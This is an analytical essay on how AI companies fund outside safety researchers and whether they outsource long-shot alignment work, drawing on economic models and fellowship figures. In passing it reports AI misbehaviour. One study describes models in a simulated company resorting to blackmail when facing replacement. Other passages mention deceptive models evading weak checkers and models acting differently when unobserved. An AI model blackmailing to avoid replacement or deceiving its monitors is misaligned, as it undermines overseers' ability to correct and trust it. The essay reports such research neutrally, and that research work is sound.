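# How AI companies fund outside researchers for long-shot safety work

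## How AI companies pay outside researchers, and what counts as a long shot

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models pay outside researchers to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of that work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and some smaller firms have supported outside safety research through grants, fellowships, joint funds with governments and foundations, and free use of their models.

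The larger companies also employ their own safety researchers. These teams can study a model before its release, look at its internals, change its training and run experiments that a university could not afford. Companies have given several reasons for paying outside researchers as well.

OpenAI gave its reasons for funding outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a February 2026 statement that accompanied a $7.5 million contribution to a British-run fund. It assigns itself the research that needs frontier models (the most advanced ones) and a great deal of computing power, along with safety work closely tied to building and releasing products. It assigns outsiders conceptual and theoretical work, including ideas "that may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". Another argument for funding outsiders is that their work serves as insurance. If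 today's dominant methods stop working on more capable models, every team that relied on them fails at once, and the field will need people whose work rested on different assumptions.

Anthropic's first call for fellows, for a cohort starting in March 2025, had more to do with a shortage of people. Anthropic wrote that many able engineers wanted to enter the field but did not know how, and that its earlier collaborations with outsiders had sped up progress on its own safety priorities. Google DeepMind has a third reason, which applies to problems that involve more than one company. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) raises the concern that millions of AI agents from different developers will soon trade and negotiate with one another, and that no developer can study this alone.

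These reasons call for different programs. A company that wants insurance in case its own methods fail should fund people who doubt those methods, while a company short of trained researchers should fund promising beginners and put them on questions its staff already understand.

### Four forms of support

A grant is money for a project that the applicant proposes. The company usually publishes a list of topics and chooses among the applicants, but has little say after that. For example, OpenAI let grantees choose their own methods in its Superalignment Fast Grants, a program for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It asked them for a brief email every quarter and required them to make their results public at the end. It also invited them to a shared Slack workspace and planned office hours with its own researchers.

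Companies are more closely involved in fellowships. A fellow gets a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor for a fixed term, usually some months. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors from the company pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. Anthropic describes the work as empirical research in line with its own priorities. The company therefore picks the fellows, supplies most of the topics and helps shape the methods week by week. Anthropic wants the results made public, typically as a paper. Fellows mostly work with open-source models and public interfaces, according to Anthropic's job description for its mid-2026 cohorts. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is similar. OpenAI (2026) lists priority areas, assigns mentors and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end, but does not give fellows access to internal systems.

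In a joint fund, companies, governments or foundations pool their money, and projects are chosen through a common process. The main example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the process. The institute scored more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. In the end, 60 projects were selected. OpenAI says that its contribution did not influence the selection. That claim is credible for this round because OpenAI joined late and its money went to proposals that reviewers had already vetted.

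A company can have more say in a joint fund if it helps write the call for proposals. In 2026, Google DeepMind helped write one for research on interacting AI agents, with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt), the British research agency ARIA and others. The organizers name a Google DeepMind paper as one of three that inspired the call, and each funder may attach its own conditions to the awards it pays for, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. However, researchers normally keep the intellectual property, and one selection criterion, "philanthropic fit", favors problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, which would exclude much of what companies already do if funders applied it strictly.

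The last form is credits or access to models. API credits let researchers use a company's models for free through its public interface, without access to their internals. Credits can leave the topic open but still limit the method. Thinking Machines Lab, a developer of models whose weights anyone can download, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training them further for a purpose). Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics and says the list is deliberately incomplete. But the credits pay for fine-tuning experiments and would not cover a mathematician's salary.

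Some outside researchers will get much deeper access, for work that is closer to an audit than to open-ended research. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff of four outside organizations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety practices, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of the four is Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior. Its six assessors will see code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. They will see these only for claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI beforehand, and will speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo shows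 for them.

### Four research terms

A few kinds of work recur in this field's calls for proposals. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people use AI to judge work they could not check alone. For instance, if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a second model might point the human reviewer to the suspicious passages.

Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measuring how far it surpasses the supervisor. The weak supervisor stands in for a human and the strong model for a future superhuman system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* describes this analogy as imperfect.

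Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internal activity how it reaches its outputs. Fellows at Anthropic, for example, released a tool that draws a partial diagram of the steps a model took to reach a particular answer.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, or put in a situation that brings one out, so they can study the fault. In one project by Anthropic fellows, models in a simulated company could send email on their own, and some turned to blackmail when they faced replacement.

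### How to recognize an outsourced long shot

A long shot is a project that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. A research question is off-roadmap for a company if the company has no team working on it and no stated plan to start. An outsourced long shot is an off-roadmap long shot that the company pays outsiders to try.

A company would be funding an outsourced long shot if, for example, it paid two university theorists for two years to try to prove that a checker with limited computing power can always catch a hidden fault in the work of a much more capable system. The theorists would most likely find no proof, or one that depends on assumptions no real model meets. In this example, the chance of a usable theorem is one in twenty, but such a theorem would give developers a guarantee that did not weaken as models improved. The company's own safety staff all run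 experiments on language models, and it has no theorists and no announced plan to hire any.

Suppose the same company pays a fellow for four months to measure how often its monitoring software misses harmful code when an AI agent works on longer tasks. The fellow's mentor leads the team that built the software. The project will almost certainly produce a set of error rates and a decent paper, and the company may well use the results to improve its product. The project may even do more for safety over the next year than the theorists do. It still meets neither criterion, because success is likely and the company has a team working on the question.

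A project can also meet one condition without the other. A fellow might try something very ambitious that the mentor's team is also trying, which would be a long shot on the company's roadmap. A careful survey of a subject the company ignores would be off the roadmap but low-risk.

Real cases are harder to judge than invented ones, partly because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the research question. The theorists' project looks like something a company already does if it is described as "scalable oversight", but not if it is described as a search for a particular kind of proof. The narrower description is better for this purpose, since what matters is whether anybody at the company would do this work if the outsiders did not. Companies also do not publish everything their staff work on. An outsider has to rely on the teams, research agendas and papers that were public at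 the time of the award, and can mistake a secret project for a gap.

Projects backed by joint funds are harder to classify, because a question may be off-roadmap for one contributor and central to another. For example, the Alignment Project funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict what kind of model they will get. The work looks like a long shot, but whether it is off-roadmap for OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic depends on what their training teams are doing, which the companies mostly don't disclose.

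### The main programs

The table lists the programs by launch date. Most of the terms come from the funders' own announcements, including OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

| Program and launch | Funders | Total | Size of award | Length | Who selects |
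|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, late 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; several philanthropic donors | Over $10M | 11 grantees in one cohort shared over $5M | – | Meridian Institute managed the fund at first; the Frontier Model Forum took over in 2025 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10M | $100,000 to $2M; $150,000 for graduate students | One year for students | OpenAI |
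| Anthropic Fellows Program, early 2025 | Anthropic | – | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Four months (six at first) | Anthropic; the nonprofit Constellation handles applications |
| Alignment Project, July 2025 | UK AISI and other public bodies; OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic; philanthropic and private funders | Over £15M at launch, £27M by February 2026 | £50,000 to £1M | – | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board |
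| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, April 2026 | OpenAI | – | Monthly stipend, computing support and API credits | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | OpenAI |
| Multi-agent safety call, June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA, Google.org | Up to $10M | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1M | One to two years | The funders; Schmidt Sciences runs the call |
| Thinking Machines safety grants, August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | – | Up to $50,000 in credits | – | Thinking Machines Lab |

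OpenAI did not pay for all of the Fast Grants. On launch day, Aschenbrenner thanked Schmidt for his support (*Superalignment Fast Grants*, 2023). A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that half or more of the money came from Schmidt's side, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the split.

Anthropic publishes what each fellow receives but not the total it has spent. At current rates, a four-month fellowship costs roughly $127,000, a little over half of it for the stipend and the rest for computing. According to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, each fellow in the first cohort received $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for research costs, or around $115,000 over that cohort's longer term. More than 200 people have taken part. If they all used their full budgets, Anthropic has spent something like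 $25 million, more than twice the size of the Fast Grants. This estimate is rough and probably high, but it suggests that the fellowship is large for this field.

The table leaves out general support for academic AI research. Google, Microsoft and Meta all fund such research through partnerships, residencies or student places, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), but only part of it concerns safety. The table also leaves out grant programs run by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans for one on helping society withstand the effects of more capable AI.

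There are three main views of what this money is for. The first is that companies leave long shots to outsiders because their own staff are busy with methods the next model needs. The second is that the programs extend the companies' existing research agendas and let them try out people they may later hire. The third is that the money buys the companies a reputation for taking safety seriously and influence over the researchers best placed to criticize them.

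## The view that companies leave long shots to outsiders

OpenAI argued for dividing safety research between its own staff and outsiders when it announced its grant to the Alignment Project. The announcement came on February 19, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026).

One of OpenAI's arguments is that labs lack a comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. In economics, an organization has a comparative advantage in the work for which it gives up the least. OpenAI's researchers may be better at proofs than some of the academics it helps to fund, but an hour they spend on a proof is an hour away from experiments on unreleased models, which nobody outside the company can run. A professor of complexity theory gives up no such experiments, so it makes sense to leave the proofs to academics even if the company's staff are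 better at everything.

OpenAI also wants outside research in case today's methods fail. It expects that breakthroughs on the way to more general AI may change the alignment problem, so it wants some people to be doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, similarly said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. She described the grant as a complement to the company's internal work.

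The safety work OpenAI does itself mostly involves learning from models it already has. Much of its internal effort goes into methods that should improve as fast as the models do. OpenAI also relies on "iterative deployment", its term for releasing more capable systems gradually and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. This works well if early failures are small and resemble the later ones. OpenAI says it wants outsiders for the case where a much more capable model fails in some new way, which gradual release handles badly.

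Any company would describe its motives favorably when announcing a donation. OpenAI also writes that "much" of its internal effort goes into scalable methods, so its own staff could include theorists. But there is an economic argument for leaving long shots to outsiders that does not depend on OpenAI's sincerity.

### Why early research may belong outside firms

The usual economic case for university research is that firms invest too little in basic research because they cannot capture the full value of its discoveries. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, assume instead that a firm can own an idea completely at every stage, and they still find that early research can belong in universities. They argue that researchers who choose their own projects cost less to employ than researchers who are directed, but may not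 stay on the task.

In the model, a line of research has several stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a researcher can take a practical approach, which moves the line forward with probability p, or an alternative approach, which does not move it forward. Researchers learn which approach they would enjoy more only after looking at the problem, and with probability α (alpha) it is the practical one.

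A university lets them do as they like, so they accept a wage R, equal to what they could earn in some other job. A firm makes them take the practical approach every time. Doing the work they like less costs them z in lost enjoyment, and they ask the firm for a wage of R + (1 − α)z to make up for it. If V is the value of reaching the next stage, then one researcher is worth

- p × V − R − (1 − α)z to a firm, and
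- α × p × V − R to a university.

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the firm does better than the university when p × V is greater than z. V is small at the start of a line of research, when many stages could still go wrong, and grows as the research nears completion. The firm therefore gains on the university with each stage and, once ahead, stays ahead, so universities should handle the early stages and firms the later ones.

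This is not yet enough to justify the university, because at a very early stage both the university and the firm may lose money. University research is worth paying for at an earlier stage than a firm's research only if αz is greater than R. This means α must be greater than the free researcher's wage divided by the directed researcher's wage. If free researchers earn half as much, they must choose the useful approach more than half of the time.

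For example, suppose a free researcher costs $100,000 a year and a directed one costs $200,000. Free researchers choose the useful approach 60 percent of the time, and a researcher who takes that approach has a 5 percent chance of success. With these figures, z is $250,000. The table shows the expected gain or loss from one researcher, depending on how much reaching the next stage is worth.

| Value of reaching the next stage | Directed researcher | Free researcher |
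|---|---|---|
| $3 million | −$50,000 | −$10,000 |
| $3.6 million | −$20,000 | +$8,000 |
| $4.5 million | +$25,000 | +$35,000 |
| $10 million | +$300,000 | +$200,000 |

If the next stage is worth between about $3.3 million and $4 million, only the free researcher is worth paying. The free researcher remains the better choice up to $5 million, and above that the firm should direct the work itself. The result is sensitive to α, the probability that a free researcher chooses the useful approach. If α were only 40 percent, free researchers would not be worth paying until the next stage was worth $5 million. Directed researchers would still break even at $4 million, so there would be no range in which only outsiders made sense.

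Real wage gaps may be smaller than the one in this example. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found salary differences of roughly 20 to 30 percent. If free researchers earn 20 to 30 percent less, they have to choose the useful approach at least 70 to 80 percent of the time, which is hard to do on an open-ended theoretical problem. Aghion and colleagues reply that the study covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists would not join a firm at any salary, and a university is the only way to get their work. This point seems strong in AI safety, where some researchers object to the companies that build the models. The wage gap in AI is probably also wider than in biology.

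The model becomes more relevant to alignment once the alternative approach can produce something valuable. Suppose a firm owns an idea that could support two projects. One is two stages from a product and the other is five, but the longer project has a much larger payoff. At university wages the longer project may be the better investment, while at the firm's wages it loses money. The firm then puts all its researchers on the shorter project, even though it could manage both. Aghion and colleagues show that this holds however many new lines of research a side idea might open up, provided that each would lose money if it began inside the firm. A better monitoring tool for AI agents resembles the two-stage project, and a theory of when monitoring must fail is more like the five-stage one.

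Moving an idea into a firm too soon can also lower its chance of success. In one example, an eight-stage line of research succeeds 7.8 percent of the time if universities do the first three stages and firms do the last five. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because the firm hires only about two researchers for the second stage, far fewer than a university would. The drop is this large in good part because the example assumes academics cost nothing, but it makes sense that an early move to any expensive employer would lower the chance.

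Some companies have tried to avoid this by giving their own staff more freedom. Google and 3M reportedly let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But a manager who has granted freedom can take it back, and has more reason to do so as a project gets closer to success. Researchers know this and ask for higher wages in advance. An AI company may move staff from an odd idea to its next release within two months, but it would find it harder to redirect a grant it has already paid.

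The model explains why early research should happen outside firms, but not why a company would pay for it. In the model, the funder is a government agency or a similar public-minded body. A company that funds published research pays the full cost and shares the benefit with its competitors, so it needs another reason to fund it, and the best candidate is insurance.

### Why it matters that the bets fail separately

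Suppose a funder backs 50 projects, each with a 2 percent chance of success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 percent.

Now suppose that all 50 projects depend on one assumption, which has a 30 percent chance of being true, and that they all fail if it is false. To keep each project's overall chance of success at 2 percent, its chance when the assumption is true must be 2 divided by 30, or about 6.7 percent. If the assumption holds, the chance that at least one project succeeds is about 97 percent, so the overall chance is only 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29 percent. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but in the second case the successes occur together, when the funder needs only one of them.

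More money does little to help the second funder, whose projects share the assumption. Doubling the number of projects to 100 raises that funder's chance of a success from 29 percent to just under 30, and adding more projects can't raise it above 30. If the projects were independent, the same doubling would raise the chance from 64 to 87 percent.

By these figures, a company with a large safety team could gain more from outside research than from adding in-house projects. If the company has 40 projects that all depend on the shared assumption, it has a 28 percent chance of at least one success. Ten more projects of the same kind would add about one percentage point, while ten independent projects, also with a 2 percent chance each, would raise the total to 41 percent. Even if the outsiders had only about a 0.13 percent chance per project, a fifteenth of the insiders' chance, their ten independent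 projects would add as much as ten more in-house ones.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But much in-house safety work might share the assumption that alignment observed in situations developers control, such as training and testing, carries over to long tasks in the outside world. Resolution, a nonprofit that began under the name Sequent, is looking for principled reasons to believe this. In the plan quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*, it calls the approach of most frontier labs "essentially reactive" and says their methods give no principled insight into when they will fail. Resolution has an interest in making that contrast sharp, since it has to explain why anyone should fund it. But a company can only test its models in situations it controls, so the assumption is real. Resolution also says that all of its own bets could fail.

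In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model whether competing organizations will choose projects that fail together. In their model, two rivals each choose an approach to the same problem, and the one with the better result gets the whole reward. If one rival moves to a less common approach, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society gains from this, but the rival that moved gets nothing for it, so both choose approaches that are more alike than would be best for society.

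This result depends on unusual approaches costing more or being less likely to work. Otherwise both society and the rivals would want the approaches to be as different as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society has any preference for correlation in itself. In the model of *The road not taken*, more intense competition leads firms to try a wider variety of projects with less duplication. Unusual approaches to alignment probably do cost more, since few people know them and there is little existing code to build on. But companies publish much of their safety research, and a race for a single prize describes that research poorly.

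*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) describes a mechanism that fits better. Its example is the car industry, which for decades put almost all its research into gasoline engines although people expected demand for alternatives to grow. In the paper's model, a scientist divides time between a technology in current use and one that may replace it. By the time the replacement comes into use, somebody else may have improved on the scientist's version and taken the reward. The more likely this is, the more time the scientist spends on the current technology, and when it is almost certain, the scientist spends nearly all of it there. Society would gain if scientists spent more time on the replacement, because later improvements build on the early work no matter who gets paid for them.

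Safety staff working toward a release date are in a somewhat similar position. A method for models that do not exist yet does nothing for the next release, and competitors can read the paper for free. Acemoglu suggests that researchers with unusual beliefs partly correct the problem. Someone convinced that today's methods will fail will work on the alternative even when the rewards favor today's methods. A company may find it hard to employ many such people on its main projects, but it can give them grants.

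Paying outsiders does not guarantee variety, however. Dasgupta and Maskin end by complaining that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". In *Maximizing the value of science*, Mandler (2011) found that scientists who always choose the project with the highest expected value will prefer slight variations on existing work to new lines that would produce more in the end. In his model, less communication between scientists can help. If he is right, the shared Slack workspace that OpenAI offered its Fast Grant recipients had a drawback as well as a benefit. Fifty theorists might also share an assumption, for instance that real neural networks satisfy the conditions of their theorems. A funder who wants the 64 percent has to consider how the projects differ as well as how good each one is.

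### Two objections

Theorists who work far from the models may miss what matters. Suppose someone proves that a weak checker can catch a deceptive model, provided the model cannot tell which answers the checker will look at. Staff who watch the models every day might already know that models often can tell. The theorist could spend two years on a result that an engineer would have quickly ruled out. In terms of Aghion and colleagues' model, α is low for researchers who cannot see the problem clearly, and if it is low enough, the case for outside research fails.

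The best reply is that company staff have this advantage only with existing models. If outside research is meant to prepare for models that behave differently, close knowledge of today's models is less useful and can lead people to mistake a temporary quirk for a permanent one. This reply is more convincing for some questions than for others. A theorist studying what any checker with limited computing power can verify doesn't need to see a company's training data, but one studying how language models learn to deceive probably does.

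Companies can also give access to people they do not employ, as OpenAI has agreed to do for its embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of the four groups, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. Another, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI made these agreements for assessment, after public failures and under political pressure, and they do not help grant-funded mathematicians. But a company that can let outsiders inspect a training run could also let a theorist check one assumption against a real model.

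The other objection is that a company may ignore results it did not ask for. Perhaps nobody on its staff is assigned to read them, and the employee best able to use a new idea is busy with another project. Using the idea may also mean retraining a model or delaying a release. Aghion and colleagues' model strengthens this objection, because a firm in that model neglects early ideas for a good financial reason, which still applies after the firm has paid for the research.

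Outside results are usually public, so if OpenAI ignores a theorem, another company, a government or another academic can still use it. In the model, several stages of research also take place outside before a firm has any reason to take over, so a company that does nothing with a first result may be waiting for the third or fourth. And a company whose own methods had stopped working would have good reason to look for alternatives.

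That last point assumes the company would have time to develop an outside idea. If the idea needs three years of development and the next model is due in four months, it will be ready too late to help. A company could reduce this risk by employing a few people who follow the outside work closely and know how to try it on a real model, which would cost far less than doing all the research itself. If a company says it depends on outsiders for its fallback plans but has nobody who reads their papers, it probably does not mean it.

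### What to expect if the view is right

If companies use outsiders for long shots, most of the projects they fund should address questions that their own teams are not studying, with a lot of theory and work from other disciplines among them. The Alignment Project, whose topics range from cryptography to cognitive science, seems to fit this pattern. The priority areas of OpenAI's own fellowship, which include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of agents, look much closer to what a company needs for its products.

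Companies should also be willing to fund people who want to replace their methods. Resolution plans to do almost exactly what OpenAI says outsiders should do, but its only initial funder is a philanthropic one, Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later, so a company may yet contribute. For now, its philanthropic funding is much larger than the $7.5 million OpenAI has given for this kind of work.

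The company should have little say in which projects are funded. Its staff know the current methods best and are likely to mark down proposals that reject them, often for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The company could pay into a fund that others run, or let applicants propose their own questions and accept some that its reviewers dislike. A list of suggested topics need not do much harm. Aghion and colleagues found that mild incentives can improve early academic research, because they redirect people who only slightly prefer something else and leave the rest alone. A mentor who steers the work every week interferes more. In the model, research is private when someone other than the researcher chooses the approach, so a closely supervised fellow's work counts as private even without an employment contract.

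Results are the hardest evidence to judge because most long shots fail. Even if 50 independent projects each have a 2 percent chance of success, there is a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. A few years without a breakthrough would therefore be weak evidence against this view. The evidence against it would be stronger if nearly every project did roughly what its proposal promised, or if the papers were hard to tell apart from the company's own. Judging the results requires comparing what each project produced with what it originally set out to do. A count of papers is not enough, because a theorist whose main idea fails can usually publish something smaller.

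## The view that outside programs extend the company's own agenda and recruit for it

On this view, companies use fellowships partly to get more of the safety research they already do and partly to assess potential hires. A company can pay outsiders to do the research, assign its staff to mentor them, and watch them work for several months before deciding whether to offer them jobs. People who hold this view therefore don't expect many long shots from fellowships. Most of the evidence comes from how Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs.

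### From application to paper at Anthropic

Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program must be fluent in Python programming and free to work full-time for four months, but they do not need a PhD, a published paper or machine learning experience. Anthropic screens them with a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, much as technology companies do when hiring engineers. Its notice for the mid-2026 cohorts lists interest in a full-time job at Anthropic among the signs of a good fit. The Python requirement alone excludes some people a funder of long shots would want, such as a complexity theorist who does not write code.

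Anthropic then matches fellows with mentors, who pitch projects. The subjects it lists range from scalable oversight and interpretability to security and model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Few companies study model welfare, but if an Anthropic employee can propose and supervise a project on it, the company already has someone working on the question. A fellow's project could still be a long shot, but it will rarely fall outside the company's own research agenda.

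Suppose an applicant wants to spend her four months trying to prove that a certain kind of monitoring must eventually fail. She would need a mentor willing to spend an hour or more on it each week. A mentor who doubts the idea can supervise somebody else, so she will probably have to choose from the projects on offer. Fellows do help shape their projects, and she might persuade her mentor to include a small theoretical question, but she is unlikely to get four months for the proof.

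Two features of the program fit this view less well. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, although a company that only wanted extra labor would presumably give them its internal tools. Security could explain the limited access, since fellows are not employees and, according to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, do not work from Anthropic's offices, though they can visit regularly. Fellows also publish their research, so competitors get the results for free. Papers help Anthropic attract applicants and judge fellows, but it could recruit without making the research public, and other researchers benefit from the publication.

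In the same notice, Anthropic says it believes that the most important AI research will be "big science", and that its own staff work as one team on a few large projects instead of many small puzzles. People who believe this will naturally ask newcomers to join research that is already under way. A funder who wanted insurance against the failure of current methods would instead pay for many projects with little in common.

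Anthropic also runs fellowships for work that has little to do with safety. A September notice from the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) lists separate tracks for machine learning performance and reinforcement learning. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two more fellowships, for scientists and for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law. These fellows will build tests, datasets and training environments to improve the reasoning of Claude, Anthropic's model. They earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with about $67,000 for a safety fellow. Datasets from an earlier group of more than 20 scientists already inform Claude's training. Anthropic evidently finds four-month fellowships useful for product work too, though this doesn't show what the safety program is for.

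### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published two sets of results for the safety program, one in its notice for the mid-2026 cohorts and the other in late 2026.

| | Notice for mid-2026 cohorts | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published work |
| Jobs | Over 40% received a full-time offer from Anthropic | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic |

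Both percentages are lower in the later set, but the program did not necessarily get worse. The late-2026 total may include fellows who had just finished or were still working. If 35 of 200 fellows had not had time to publish, and 80 percent of the other 165 had published, the overall rate would be 66 percent. Anthropic also changed its wording from producing papers to publishing work. A fellow may have written a paper but not yet released it, while "work" could include a tool or a blog post.

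The 40 percent figure counts job offers, while the 35 percent figure counts fellows who joined, and some people turn down offers. If Anthropic still made offers to 40 percent of fellows, about seven in eight accepted. The share of fellows that Anthropic wanted to hire may not have changed.

A publication rate of 65 or 80 percent is high for such short projects, many of them by people new to the field. It suggests that mentors choose questions a fellow can answer in time. The rate does not measure the number of separate papers, because fellows often share one. It also does not measure whether the papers mattered or how many projects met their original aim.

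The hiring rate is better evidence for this view. It implies that around 60 or 70 fellows have joined Anthropic, a large number in a small field. But a company that ran the program only to train people for the field might also hire a third of its fellows, because it had met them and liked their work. Some fellows would have joined Anthropic without the program. At about $127,000 per fellow, Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 for each one it hires. That is a lot to pay for recruitment alone, so Anthropic probably values the research as well.

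### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship on April 6, 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The program resembles Anthropic's. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports the same stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants who pass the first stage take technical tests and talk to mentors. Constellation, which handles applications for Anthropic, provides a workspace in Berkeley.

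OpenAI says it is especially interested in empirical work. Its priority areas include several subjects that matter to a company with products to protect, such as severe misuse and scalable ways of reducing harm. They also include ethics and privacy-preserving safety methods, and it invited social scientists and human-computer interaction researchers to apply. A sociologist might raise a question that none of OpenAI's safety engineers had considered, but she would have to answer it by February without access to the company's internal systems.

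OpenAI's announcement does not explain who proposes the projects. OpenAI also does not appear to have published a list of them or the names of the first fellows, who started on September 14, 2026. The cohort has had little time to produce results, but a list of topics would show whether anyone is working on a question that OpenAI's own teams do not study.

MATS, a separate program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, gives some idea of how OpenAI's researchers choose projects as mentors. It has a group of 18 mentors from OpenAI. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, most fellows in the group will work on something that fits a mentor's current research, and a close match with one or two mentors matters more than a broad interest in safety. One suggested project is an automatic reviewer that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests for more permissions. Sam Arnesen,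 one of the mentors, has already worked on such reviews at OpenAI.

The MATS list also allows for conceptual work, for instance on the concentration of power, and one mentor names theoretical alignment among his fields. This matters for the first view too, because if OpenAI employs people who work on theory, some theoretical questions that look off-roadmap to outsiders may be on the company's roadmap. OpenAI may give fellows in its own program more freedom than MATS fellows get. But OpenAI's own fellows will also work closely with its mentors, who can most easily supervise work in areas they know.

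### Why Anthropic keeps safety research in the business

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a reason for doing safety research inside the company, in an announcement mainly about charity. It plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

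Anthropic will keep its safety and interpretability research in the business rather than move it into the fund. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the company says this is because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping its support for biomedical research and its discounts for nonprofits in the business.

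If safety research helps Anthropic commercially, the company has a business reason to want more of it, including from fellows. This fits the second view better than the first, since research closest to current products usually has the clearest commercial value. However, Anthropic was describing its safety research as a whole. Some projects may have no foreseeable commercial use, and a long shot that succeeded could be worth a great deal to the company.

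The fund could in principle pay for long shots with no commercial value. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Anthropic's announcement, which gives "large donations to traditional nonprofits" as one possible use. That could include safety research groups, since some are nonprofits. But Anthropic has not published rules on who may receive money, and the example it gives concerns the effect of AI on jobs. It has neither promised to fund outside safety research nor ruled it out.

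Even a small share of the fund would be large for this field. According to a Business Today headline, Anthropic reportedly hopes for a valuation of $2 trillion when it goes public. At that valuation, 5 percent of the company would be worth $100 billion. A thousandth of that would be $100 million, about four times the rough estimate of what Anthropic has spent on its safety fellows so far. But Anthropic will own the fund outright and has not yet said who will decide where the money goes. If its own safety staff choose the projects, they may prefer the kind of research they already do.

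### The case for close direction

Anthropic presents the fellowship as good for both the field and the company. In the year before the launch, its staff finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many of the resulting papers appeared at leading conferences or in leading journals. Anthropic had found that such work could speed up its own safety research even when the collaborators were new to the field. It also wanted a wider range of perspectives.

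Newcomers often lack research judgment more than technical skill. They have to learn which questions they can answer in a few months, which results would change anybody's mind and when to give up. Papers are a poor way to learn this because they mostly leave out the failed attempts. Suppose a fellow finds that a model behaves badly whenever there is no sign that anyone is watching. A mentor who has run similar experiments might notice a hint in the prompt about what the experimenter wants to see. The fellow removes the hint and finds within two days that the effect disappears. Without the mentor, she might have spent two of her four months on it.

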